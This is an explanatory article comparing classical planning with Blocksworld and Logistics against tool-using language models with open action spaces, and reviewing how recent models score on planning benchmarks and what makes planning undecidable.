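# Planning with open action spaces and no stated preconditions, compared with Blocksworld and Logistics

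## What does a classical planner know that a tool-using model does not?

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) dates the field to about 1966, when researchers wanted a wheeled robot, Shakey, to act on its own. The Stanford Research Institute developed the planning program STRIPS for Shakey in 1971. Researchers have since tested most planning programs on artificial problems with complete rules, such as Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table, and Logistics, in which trucks and airplanes deliver packages.

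Companies now use large language models to book travel or answer customers. The models do this through tools, which are programs they call by writing out a name and some inputs. A model handling a customer's complaint is often given little more than a list of tools and the kinds of input they accept, whereas a planner in Blocksworld or Logistics is given a finite list of objects and actions and an exact rule for each action.

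*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) divides planning into two jobs. The first is to discover which actions exist, what each requires and what each brings about. The second is to choose actions and order them to reach the goal without one action interfering with another. Classical planners do only the second, because a person has already done the first and written the results down as a model of the problem. A language model with tools often has to do both at once.

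### The classical planning problem

Classical planning means finding a sequence of actions from a known initial state to a goal, with full information and actions that always have the same result. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, builds the formal definition from five parts:

- *S*, a finite set of states
- *A*, a finite set of actions
- γ, a transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state
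- *s*₀, the initial state
- *G*, the set of goal states

The function γ may have no value for some pairs (*s*, *a*), which means that action *a* is not applicable in state *s*. A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ⟩. Applying them in turn from *s*₀ gives γ(*s*₀, *a*₁) = *s*₁, γ(*s*₁, *a*₂) = *s*₂, and so on. The plan is a solution if every action is applicable when its turn comes and the last state *s*ₙ belongs to *G*.

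In Nau's terms, a shortest solution has the fewest actions, an optimal solution has the lowest total cost, and a minimal solution no longer reaches the goal if any of its actions are removed. A minimal solution isn't always the shortest. If *a*₁ alone reaches the goal, and the sequence *a*₂, *a*₃, *a*₄, *a*₅ also reaches it but needs all four actions, the four-action plan is minimal even though a one-action plan exists.

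Classical planning relies on a set of simplifying assumptions. In Aiello and Georgievski's list, the number of states is finite, the planner has complete information about the initial state, each action has exactly one outcome, only the actions in the plan change anything, and time is not modeled explicitly. A plan either meets the goal or fails to. Most real environments violate at least one of these assumptions, so Nau treats a classical model as a source of predictions that is good enough where its errors are rare and do little harm.

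Writing out every state is hopeless for all but tiny problems, so planners describe a state as a set of facts and an action as a rule for changing them. A precondition is a fact that must hold before the action can run. An effect is a fact that the action makes true or false. Write pre(*a*) for the preconditions, add(*a*) for the facts that become true and del(*a*) for the facts that become false. Action *a* is applicable in *s* when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the next state is

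γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

Every other fact keeps its old value.

### A Blocksworld problem, step by step

The standard notation for these rules is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) introduced in *PDDL* for a planning competition. They designed it to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning which facts there are, which actions are possible and what the actions do, and deliberately left out advice about which action to try when. A domain file contains the predicates (the kinds of fact) and the actions. A separate problem file contains the objects, the initial state and the goal, so one domain file can serve any number of problems.

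Blocksworld has little practical use, as Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, admit, but it is simple and clear, and planning researchers have used it as an example more than any other domain since the 1960s. Here is its pick-up action in PDDL:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x - block)
  :precondition (and (hand-empty)
                     (on-table ?x)
                     (clear ?x))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
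               (not (hand-empty))
               (not (on-table ?x))
               (not (clear ?x))))
```

The question mark indicates a variable, which here can stand for any block. A block is clear when it has nothing on top of it and the hand is not holding it. In words, the hand can pick up a block if the hand is empty and the block is clear and on the table. Afterwards the hand holds the block, and all three preconditions have become false. The domain has three more actions, and *Documentation Retrieval Improves Planning Language Generation* (2025) includes PDDL for the full set, with these rules:

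| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | hand empty, x on table, x clear | holding x | hand empty, x on table, x clear |
| put-down(x) | holding x | hand empty, x on table, x clear | holding x |
| stack(x, y) | holding x, y clear | hand empty, x on y, x clear | holding x, y clear |
| unstack(x, y) | hand empty, x on y, x clear | holding x, y clear | hand empty, x on y, x clear |

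A typical Blocksworld problem, from course slides at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, starts with blocks A, B and C side by side on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B, B on C, and C on the table, which a planner can build in four actions.

| After | Facts that are true |
|---|---|
| (start) | A, B and C on table; A, B and C clear; hand empty |
| pick-up(B) | holding B; A and C on table; A and C clear |
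| stack(B, C) | B on C; A and C on table; A and B clear; hand empty |
| pick-up(A) | holding A; B on C; C on table; B clear |
| stack(A, B) | A on B; B on C; C on table; A clear; hand empty |

The order of the actions matters. If the plan instead opened with pick-up(A) and stack(A, B), A would be on top of B, so B would not be clear and pick-up(B) would not be applicable until the hand took A off again. A planner can detect this by checking one precondition before the robot moves any blocks.

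A program called a validator can do the same bookkeeping for a finished plan. It checks that every action is applicable when its turn comes and that the last state satisfies the goal. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) uses a validator, VAL, rather than comparing a model's plan with a stored answer, because a problem can have several correct plans. For example, one sample problem in *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a planning benchmark for language models, has a stored plan of four actions. GPT-4's plan had six, two of which moved a red block off a blue one unnecessarily, but it still reached the goal and so counted as a success.

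Logistics works the same way with different rules. The domain dates from the 1998 competition. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as delivering packages by truck within cities and by airplane between them. Its six actions are loading and unloading a truck, loading and unloading an airplane, driving and flying. A truck cannot leave its city, and an airplane can land only at airports. A package going from a house in one city to a house in another therefore needs at least nine actions, even if every vehicle is already in the right place: load, drive and unload the first truck; load, fly and unload the airplane; then load, drive and unload the second truck.

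### How many actions are there?

An action such as stack(x, y) is a template. Filling in every parameter with an object gives a ground action, such as stack(A, B), and plans consist of ground actions. With *n* blocks, Blocksworld has *n* ways to pick up a block and *n* ways to put one down. Stacking involves an ordered pair of different blocks, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) possibilities, and unstacking gives the same number again. The total is

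*n* + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1) + *n*(*n* − 1) = 2*n*².

Three blocks give 18 ground actions and five give 50, excluding stack(A, A) and unstack(A, A). Under the rules that Bacchus (2000) wrote for a later contest in *Subset of PDDL for the AIPS2000 Planning Competition*, every way of filling in the parameters produces an instance of the action, which would make 60 for five blocks. The extra ten can never run, because a block cannot sit on itself and cannot be clear while the hand is holding it.

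Preconditions shrink the list further at each step. At the start of the three-block problem, only the three pick-up actions out of 18 are applicable. The states are also easy to count. Three blocks have 13 arrangements with the hand empty and nine with a block in the hand, so the problem has 22 reachable states.

A finite set of actions can still be very large. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, which works out at 455,058 ground actions. In a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million ways to fill in the loading action alone. Trying every action would be inefficient, but a short file defines them all, and a program can use that file to check whether any given action is applicable.

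### Two assumptions that close the world

The initial state of the three-block problem does not include on(A, B), so a planner concludes that A is not on B. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named this the closed world assumption: a system takes any positive fact it cannot prove to be false. PDDL, the planning language of Ghallab and colleagues, applies this assumption to the initial state unless the domain definition includes an "open-world" requirement.

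The problem also never states that there is no block D. Concluding this requires the assumption that the only individuals that exist are those in the database, which Reiter (1981) listed separately as domain closure in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*. Bacchus's competition rules applied this assumption by requiring every problem to list all its objects. No action in Blocksworld or Logistics creates a new object, so the list stays complete throughout the plan.

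Either assumption can hold without the other. For example, a school may have a complete list of its pupils but incomplete records of their allergies, so a blank in the allergy column does not show that a pupil has none. A third rule, that facts an action does not mention stay the same, is easy to confuse with these two, and Aiello and Georgievski conflate it with the closed world assumption. The third rule covers change from one state to the next, whereas the closed world assumption determines what is false within a single state.

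A closed-world benchmark, then, is a planning test that lists all its objects, actions and rules and treats any unstated fact as false.

### A refund with six tools

Now take a support agent, here a language model working for an online shop. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The message comes with an email address and no order number. The agent has six tools:

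```
find_customer(query: text)
list_orders(customer_id: text)
get_order(order_id: text)
issue_refund(order_id: text, amount: number, reason: text)
search_help(query: text)
send_message(customer_id: text, body: text)
```

Each line, together with a short description such as "Refunds a customer for an order", is a tool schema: the name of a tool, what it is for, and the types of input it takes. A tool call is one use of a tool with specific inputs. The sequence of calls and returned results in one attempt at a task is a trajectory. A good trajectory for the refund might run as follows:

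1. find_customer, with the email address, returns customer C-207.
2. list_orders, with C-207, returns two orders, O-5512 and O-5530.
3. get_order, with O-5530, returns a kettle at $40 and a set of mugs at $12, both paid for and delivered.
4. issue_refund, with O-5530, the amount 40 and the reason "kettle arrived broken", returns refund R-88.
5. send_message, with C-207 and a short note about the refund, returns a confirmation.

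The agent could not have written this short, five-step plan in advance, even though it looks much like a Blocksworld plan. The order number in the third call comes from the result of the second, and the amount in the fourth comes from the result of the third. The first three calls change nothing in the shop's records. The agent makes them to get information it lacks, which a classical planner never needs to do because it starts with the complete initial state.

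The inputs are open as well. A refund amount can be 40, 52 or 39.99, and the reason can be any sentence. Tools like these have an open action space: no one can list the possible actions in advance, because the actions accept free text, numbers or newly created objects. Researchers who want a count have to group calls. *PhGPO* (2026), which introduces a training method for planning with tools, reports 618 tools and 1,250 patterns of inputs in Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks across many software applications. Each pattern is a group of calls, so 1,250 is not the number of different calls the tools would accept.

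The schema for issue_refund does not state the action's preconditions. Presumably the order must belong to this customer, the customer must have paid for it, it must not have been refunded already, and the amount must not exceed the price. The shop's software may enforce some of these preconditions by returning an error. Others may be written only in a staff handbook, in which case a refund that violates them goes through and the shop loses the money.

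A literal translation into PDDL would make matters worse. Under the 1998 rules of Ghallab and colleagues, an action without preconditions is always executable, so a classical planner would treat a refund of any listed order as permissible at any time. PDDL partly addressed this with a flag for actions whose preconditions the writer of the domain did not fully know. A planner could use a flagged action only as part of a larger procedure that someone had already written.

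The effects are just as uncertain. Issuing the refund may also close the order, or send the customer an automatic email that would make the fifth call a duplicate. A call to search_help will return an article without advancing the refund, though it could still be worth making if the article contains the shop's refund rules. Classical domains can also have actions that run and achieve nothing. In the briefcase example of Ghallab and colleagues, putting an object into a briefcase has no effect if the two are in different places, but the domain file includes this condition, so a planner can predict the wasted step.

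The agent cannot safely make either of the assumptions that close Blocksworld. If find_customer returns nothing, the customer may have ordered under another address. If list_orders returns two orders, it may have omitted older ones. Refund R-88 did not exist until the fourth call created it. The shop's records can also change while the agent is working. Nau lists things that can go wrong when a robot carries out a plan, including failed actions, partial information and outside events that make an action unnecessary. Each has a counterpart in the shop. For example, the payment service may time out, or a human colleague may have refunded the kettle a minute earlier.

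The table sets the refund task beside Blocksworld.

| | Blocksworld | Refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Blocks from a fixed list; 2*n*² ground actions for *n* blocks | Free text, any number, and identifiers that earlier calls return |
| Preconditions | Stated in full for every action | Absent from the schemas; some appear as errors, some not at all |
| Effects | Stated in full, always the same | Partly described; the agent learns the rest from results, if at all |
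| Observability | Complete from the start | Partial; the agent has to make calls to find things out |
| Goal | A set of facts about blocks | A request in ordinary language: refund the right item once and inform the customer |
| Plan checking | A validator applies the rules to each action and tests the final state | No complete rules to apply; a checker can inspect the shop's records afterwards or compare the calls with a reference plan, the plan stored with the task |

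### Open inputs and missing preconditions are separate properties

The refund task has both an open action space and no stated preconditions, but these are separate difficulties. Nau describes an action for drilling a hole in a piece of metal whose inputs include a geometric model of the piece and a description of the hole. No one could list all the possible inputs, but the action has explicit preconditions that a program can test: the machine must be capable of producing that hole, the drill bit must be in place, and a clamp must be holding the piece. Someone could do the same for issue_refund by adding a tool contract, a description of the tool's preconditions and effects, to its schema, and the amount and the reason would stay as open as before.

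The opposite case is a short list of choices with unstated rules. One mode of TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, comes close to this. In that mode, the model is given the travel information and makes no tool calls. *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning* (2024) explains that Blocksworld prompts state the constraints on actions, while in TravelPlanner the model has to infer hard constraints from the traveler's request and choose items that satisfy them.

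Blocksworld still has a finite list of actions when some of its rules are left out. Huang and Zhang point out that a person describing the pick-up action in natural language would probably not mention that the hand is no longer empty afterwards. In their experiments, models wrote the PDDL from such descriptions. Huang and Zhang found that they had to supply at least the name and parameters of each action, because otherwise a model had no way to determine which actions were possible. A tool schema contains roughly the same information. Five blocks would still give 50 ground actions, but the model would have to infer when each one applies.

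## How well do language models now solve closed-world planning problems?

Until late 2024, language models failed most planning tests, even when the prompt stated every rule. By 2026, the best solved slightly more problems than the strongest classical planner in a large comparison. Most of the improvement came with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

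### PlanBench and the years of low scores

Valmeekam and colleagues released the first version of PlanBench in 2022. It contains 600 Blocksworld problems and 285 Logistics problems, with eight kinds of test. In the main test, a model must produce a plan that reaches the goal. In others, it must find an optimal plan, predict the state after a series of actions, or replan after an unexpected event. The main test's prompt lists the actions and their rules in ordinary English, then gives one solved problem and one new problem. A program translates the model's answer into PDDL so that a validator can check it.

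The Blocksworld problems are small, with three to five blocks and shortest plans of two to 16 actions. Five blocks have only 866 reachable states, including those with a block in the hand. GPT-4 still solved only 206 of the 600 problems, and the older InstructGPT-3 solved 41. GPT-4 also struggled to predict the result of a plan. Given a state and a list of actions that could all run, it predicted the resulting state correctly in only 191 of 600 cases.

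PlanBench includes Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules as Blocksworld but uses misleading names. Picking up a block becomes "attack", a clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", and an empty hand is "harmony". The prompt includes the preconditions for an attack, which are that the object has province and planet and that there is harmony. The new names make no difference to a classical planner, because it doesn't use their meanings. GPT-4's score fell to 26 out of 600, and to 12 when random strings replaced the names. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes on the ordinary version probably came from matching familiar patterns, since reasoning from the rules should have worked equally well with the new names.

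Larger models improved much more on the ordinary problems than on the disguised ones. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) retested ten language models and added two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The table gives some of their results, along with the InstructGPT-3 scores from the original PlanBench tests.

| Model | Solved example in prompt? | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
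|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT-3 | Yes | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 34% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 58% | 3% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | No | 63% | 1% |
| o1-preview | No | 98% | 53% |

None of the ten ordinary language models reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a key for translating the disguised names back into the familiar ones, its score rose only to 10%. They took this as further evidence that the models were retrieving something similar to their training data, and that retrieval alone could not solve planning problems in general.

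They didn't extend that verdict to o1-preview, but they found clear limits to its planning. Its score fell to 37% when random strings replaced the names. It solved 24% of 110 larger problems, which had six to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions. The researchers also made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory fact to the goal. The model correctly labeled 27 unsolvable but wrote full plans for 54. Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, solved all 600 original problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

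Logistics produced a similar pattern. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview solved 94% of 200 ordinary problems and 52% of 200 problems with disguised names.

### A contest with the best classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that models could not have seen the answers in training. Each model received the full PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. The validator VAL checked every plan, and valid plans of any length counted.

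Three classical planners ran on the same tasks, each with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA, a common baseline in planning research, solved 204. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition, solved 227 and 234. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 233, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 solved 161 and 157. The change is recent, since the older GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks and GPT-3.5 solved none.

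Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names of actions, predicates and objects with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, DeepSeek R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to zero. The classical planners' scores stayed the same.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
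| Blocksworld: rearrange blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern on floor tiles | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: take elevator passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: collect samples and images on a planet | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
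| Transport: deliver packages by road | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total** | **234** | **205** | **245** | **231** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks depends heavily on which domains the competition included. It solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner combined, where plans repeat the same few actions many times. But it solved 31 fewer in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban combined. In Rovers it solved about half as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu, and in Miconic all three classical planners had perfect scores. Small differences also mean little when a model has a single attempt per task. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld tasks with random names (39) than with ordinary ones (35). Overall, the best model and the best planners seem roughly level, with very different strengths.

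Replacing names with random strings leaves a domain's structure intact. Gemini models expose some of their reasoning, and Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized the domain from its structure. It recognized Sokoban, for instance, from the grid and the rules for pushing. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, so its training on those domains may have helped. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Yet replacing the names lowered its score by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained most of its success, the score should have dropped much further in the domains it did not recognize.

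Some models still rely on familiar names. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed Blocksworld predicates while leaving every state, action and shortest plan unchanged. The model then produced fewer valid plans, mainly because it wrote more malformed or inapplicable actions. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more tokens (words or pieces of words) reasoning about the renamed tasks than the ordinary ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

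Language models need far more computing resources for this reasoning than classical planners do. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialized chips. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. Unlike a classical planner, which returns either a valid plan or none, a language model can return an invalid plan that looks finished, so anyone relying on it also needs a validator.

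Newer models are probably better than these scores suggest. In *MindTopo* (2026), a set of puzzles about how things connect and enclose one another, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on the planning tasks, compared with 19.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra scored 82% on the easy planning tasks and 18% on the hard ones. Scores on mazes have also risen. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of 200 hard mazes in April 2026. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved 26% of a sample of 50, at a cost of about 60 cents each. These are not PDDL tasks, so the results can't be compared directly with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245.

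### Are the plans short?

Corrêa and colleagues counted a plan that reached the goal as a success even if it took more actions than necessary. In Blocksworld, they saw Gemini models often put every block on the table and then build the goal arrangement from scratch, which can take many extra actions.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, compared Gemini 3 Pro's Blocksworld plans with the shortest possible ones. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, designed most of the problems so that a formula gives the answer. The goal is to stack certain target blocks, each of which starts in a different tower. Moving a block from a tower to the table takes two actions, unstack and put-down. Adding a target block to the new stack also takes two, pick-up and stack. The bottom target never moves. If *T* is the set of target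 blocks and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of target *b*, the shortest plan has

2 × (sum of depth(*b*) over all *b* in *T*) + 2(|*T*| − 1)

actions. In one problem with 50 blocks, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions. Gemini 3 Pro found a plan of that length.

The study's four sets of problems grow in different ways. In the last set, each tower contains two target blocks, so the formula needs adjusting. The table shows how many valid plans Gemini 3 Pro produced, how many of those were as short as possible, and how many problems LAMA solved within 60 seconds.

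| What grows | Problems | Gemini 3 Pro, valid | Gemini 3 Pro, shortest | LAMA, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers, their height and the targets together | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Number of towers, one target in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Height of towers, one target in all | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Number of towers, two targets in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | **174** | **61** | **43** | **24** |

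Gemini 3 Pro's valid plans were usually the shortest possible, though some were still very long, including one with 766 actions. But the model failed on 113 of the 174 problems, and the study's summary does not make this clear when it claims "near-perfect precision". For problems with two targets per tower, the main text gives a success rate of about 58%, while the detailed results list 18 valid plans out of 50 (36%).

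The comparison with LAMA is also weaker than it looks, because LAMA had only one minute per task. When Corrêa and colleagues allowed it 30 minutes, it solved 28 of their 45 Blocksworld tasks. Bohnet and colleagues also ran a planner that guarantees shortest plans, and it solved almost none of the tasks in 60 seconds.

With one target per tower, uncovering each target in turn and then building the stack from the bottom always gives a shortest plan. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have followed a similar procedure. Summaries of its reasoning list the blocks above each target, and its reasoning grew by about 47 tokens for each action in the plan. The model did about as well when the researchers rewrote the problems as puzzles about moving nodes in an abstract graph, so it wasn't relying only on familiar words such as "block" and "table".

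Planning is harder when two targets are in the same tower, because the shortest plan moves the upper target straight onto the new stack at the right moment instead of leaving it on the table and picking it up later. Gemini 3 Pro mostly missed this saving, and its plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. With 10 towers, LAMA found the shortest plan, which had 106 actions, while Gemini 3 Pro's plan had 132. With 12 towers, Gemini 3 Pro's plan had 182 actions and LAMA's had 260, but the shortest had 152. Gemini 3 Pro is good at carrying out an efficient procedure over hundreds of steps, but there is much less evidence that it can find the shortest plan when the obvious procedure is not the best one.

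### Failures in a straight corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models could fail on plans of only about 25 moves. It reduced Sokoban to a single corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction, and the difficulty is knowing when to stop.

One study tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B on corridors of 5 to 100 squares, each in four orientations. All three models did well on short corridors, became unreliable at around 25 to 30 moves, and failed almost completely as the corridors grew longer. In long corridors, they often repeated the same action or piece of reasoning until they reached the 32,768-token limit.

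Monti and colleagues attribute the failures to counting errors. If a model has a small chance *p* of losing count at each square, its chance of getting through a corridor of length *n* is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 2% error rate, it would have a 60% chance of getting through 25 squares and a 13% chance of getting through 100. GPT-5-mini departed from this curve at around 50 squares, where it did unusually well, possibly because of something it had memorized. When GPT-5-mini could instead write the puzzle in PDDL and pass it to a classical planner, it improved only modestly, because it often described a corridor of the wrong length.

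These results are consistent with the long plans that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 wrote in PDDL domains. A PDDL file gives every location its own name, so a model can follow the connections between locations, while in SokoBench it has to count a row of identical characters. The models tested on SokoBench were also smaller or older than the best ones Corrêa and colleagues tested. But the corridor results show that a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with choosing actions. A system that has to read the state of the world from a picture or a long printout could have the same problem.

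### Do models represent which actions are valid?

A correct plan is not enough to show whether the model that wrote it keeps track of the rules. To investigate this, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) examined the internals of a much smaller model, gemma2-9b-instruct, in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and on a simplified Logistics with airplanes but no trucks. Some copies learned from plans that Fast Downward had produced, and others from random walks, which are short series of valid actions chosen at random, with the final state as the goal. On new problems of the same size, nearly all the plans from these copies were valid and reached the goal.

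The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a model's internal activity. From the middle layers upward, the probes predicted almost perfectly whether a possible next action was valid. They were less successful at recovering the state itself, detecting whether the hand was empty but not reliably which block was on which. So the models had learned part of what a classical planner stores, with gaps in the facts that matter most for building a tower.

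Models that had this information did not always use it. At a random point in each plan, Emami and colleagues checked whether the model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. In Blocksworld, models trained on random walks passed this test 80% of the time, while those trained on Fast Downward's plans passed 9% of the time. The models trained on Fast Downward's plans had seen only useful actions in training, so they gave little probability to actions that were allowed but unhelpful.

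The ranking reversed on larger problems. With six blocks, models trained on Fast Downward's plans reached the goal 59% of the time. Those trained on random walks never did, although 72% of their plans contained only valid actions. These models could often follow the rules without being able to reach the goal. With ten blocks, neither kind of training produced a success rate above 6%. The probes could still identify valid actions in the larger problems, which again suggests that the models did not fully use the information they represented. These findings may not apply to a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is far larger and can reason at length before it answers.

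### What every prompt supplied

PlanBench, Corrêa and colleagues, and Bohnet and colleagues all gave models the complete rules for every action, a list of all the objects, the full initial state, and the goal as a set of facts. Corrêa and colleagues also used a checklist to remind the model that each action must be applicable at its point in the plan. Emami and colleagues trained their models on at least 16,000 valid plans per domain, from which the models could learn the rules. An agent handling a refund may have no such set of valid plans for the shop it is working in.

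These tests also required the whole plan at once, so the models never had to look anything up or respond to unexpected events. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) also has models act step by step in Blocksworld, but the domain's rules are still fixed and finite.

Mystery Blocksworld removes the meaningful names but keeps the rules, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 231 disguised tasks are good evidence that it can apply unfamiliar rules when given them. They do not test whether it could work out unwritten rules, such as those that a tool schema like the one for issue_refund leaves out, even though its names are meaningful.

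## What changes when an action accepts unlimited inputs?

Most planners search by listing every action applicable in the initial state and working out the state each one leads to, called a successor. They then do the same for each successor. Breadth-first search, the simplest version, checks all plans of one action, then all plans of two actions, and so on. In the three-block problem, the initial state has only three successors.

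If an action can refund any amount of money, a state can have infinitely many successors, because a refund of $40 leads to one and a refund of $39.99 to another. Breadth-first search would never finish checking plans of one action, so it would never find a plan of two actions that reaches the goal. Best-first search uses a heuristic, an estimate of the distance to the goal, to decide which state to examine next. It has the same problem, because it also lists all of a state's successors before moving on.

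*Handling Infinite Domain Parameters in Planning Through Best-First Search* (Aso-Mollar, Aineto and colleagues, 2025) explains that PDDL's developers added numbers to states in the 2003 version of the language but ruled them out as inputs to actions, to keep the set of logical states finite. For example, a truck could have a fuel level, but no action could take "37.5 liters" as an input.

### When is planning decidable?

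Planning is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer to whether a plan exists. In *When is Planning Decidable?*, Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian concluded that this is true if and only if the language has finitely many ground terms. A ground term is a name for one particular thing, such as block A. A language can have infinitely many ground terms because it has infinitely many constants or a function symbol. For example, the constant 0 and the function "next" give 0, next(0), next(next(0)) and so on.

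The result assumes classical planning with a finite set of actions and the closed world assumption. It concerns planning in general, where one algorithm must handle every possible set of actions, initial state and goal, so a particular domain with infinitely many terms may still be easy.

In the finite case, finitely many names and predicates give finitely many facts, and *m* facts give at most 2^*m* states. Three-block Blocksworld has 19 possible facts, including impossible ones such as on(A, A), so it has at most 524,288 states, of which 22 are reachable. A search that records visited states must eventually run out of new ones. Erol and colleagues reached the same conclusion by translating planning problems into logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules.

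The proof for the infinite case uses a similar translation, applied to actions that never delete facts. An action with preconditions *B*₁, …, *B*ₙ that adds the fact *A* becomes the rule "*A* if *B*₁ and … and *B*ₙ". Because true facts stay true, no action can block another, and a plan exists exactly when the goal follows from the rules. These rules form a logic program, and logic programs with function symbols can express any computation. No algorithm can tell in general whether a computation will produce a given result, so no algorithm can decide, for every planning problem, whether a plan exists. This holds even if every action has at most one precondition.

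These problems are still semi-decidable, which means a planner can find a plan whenever one exists. With text inputs, it could try all plans of one action with inputs of one character, then all plans of up to two actions with inputs of up to two characters, and so on. But no planner can always recognize when no plan exists.

The "if and only if" turned out to be slightly too strong. In *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995) showed that planning is still decidable with infinitely many constants if there are no function symbols, the initial state is finite, and actions neither delete facts nor require facts to be false. Roughly, constants that the problem never mentions are interchangeable, so one of them can stand in for all the others. This exception is unlikely to help with business software, where actions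 such as canceling an order or spending a balance delete facts.

### Actions that create new objects

Infinitely many names can also enter a problem gradually, because tools can keep creating new refunds, bookings, files or calendar entries.

*Planning with Object Creation* (Corrêa, De Giacomo and colleagues) gives the example of a new delivery company whose owner does not know how many trucks to buy. Ordinary PDDL requires a list of every truck the company might own, so the owner lists 1,000 to be safe. The best plan uses 11, and the other 989 slow the planner down. The paper therefore extends PDDL with effects that create and remove objects, so a "buy" action can produce a truck when the plan needs one.

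They proved that planning with this extension is undecidable by using actions to imitate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that writes symbols on an endless tape. Whenever the machine reaches the end of the tape created so far, an action adds another cell. Even so, each state has only finitely many successors, because an action's parameters can take only objects that already exist in that state. Breadth-first search will therefore once again find a plan if one exists. Setting a maximum plan length makes the problem decidable.

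Many planners get their heuristics from a simplified problem in which actions never delete facts. This problem is usually much easier, and the length of its solution gives a rough distance to the goal. Corrêa (2025), in *Delete-Free Planning with Object Creation is Undecidable*, proved that planning with actions that can create objects remains undecidable even with this simplification. The proof uses database rules such as "if Y comes after X, then something comes after Y". Starting from the fact that 1 comes after 0, this rule creates an endless sequence of new objects. No algorithm can tell in general whether a set of such rules will ever produce a particular fact. Corrêa turned each rule into an action that deletes nothing and creates any new object the rule requires, so that a plan exists exactly when the rules produce the fact.

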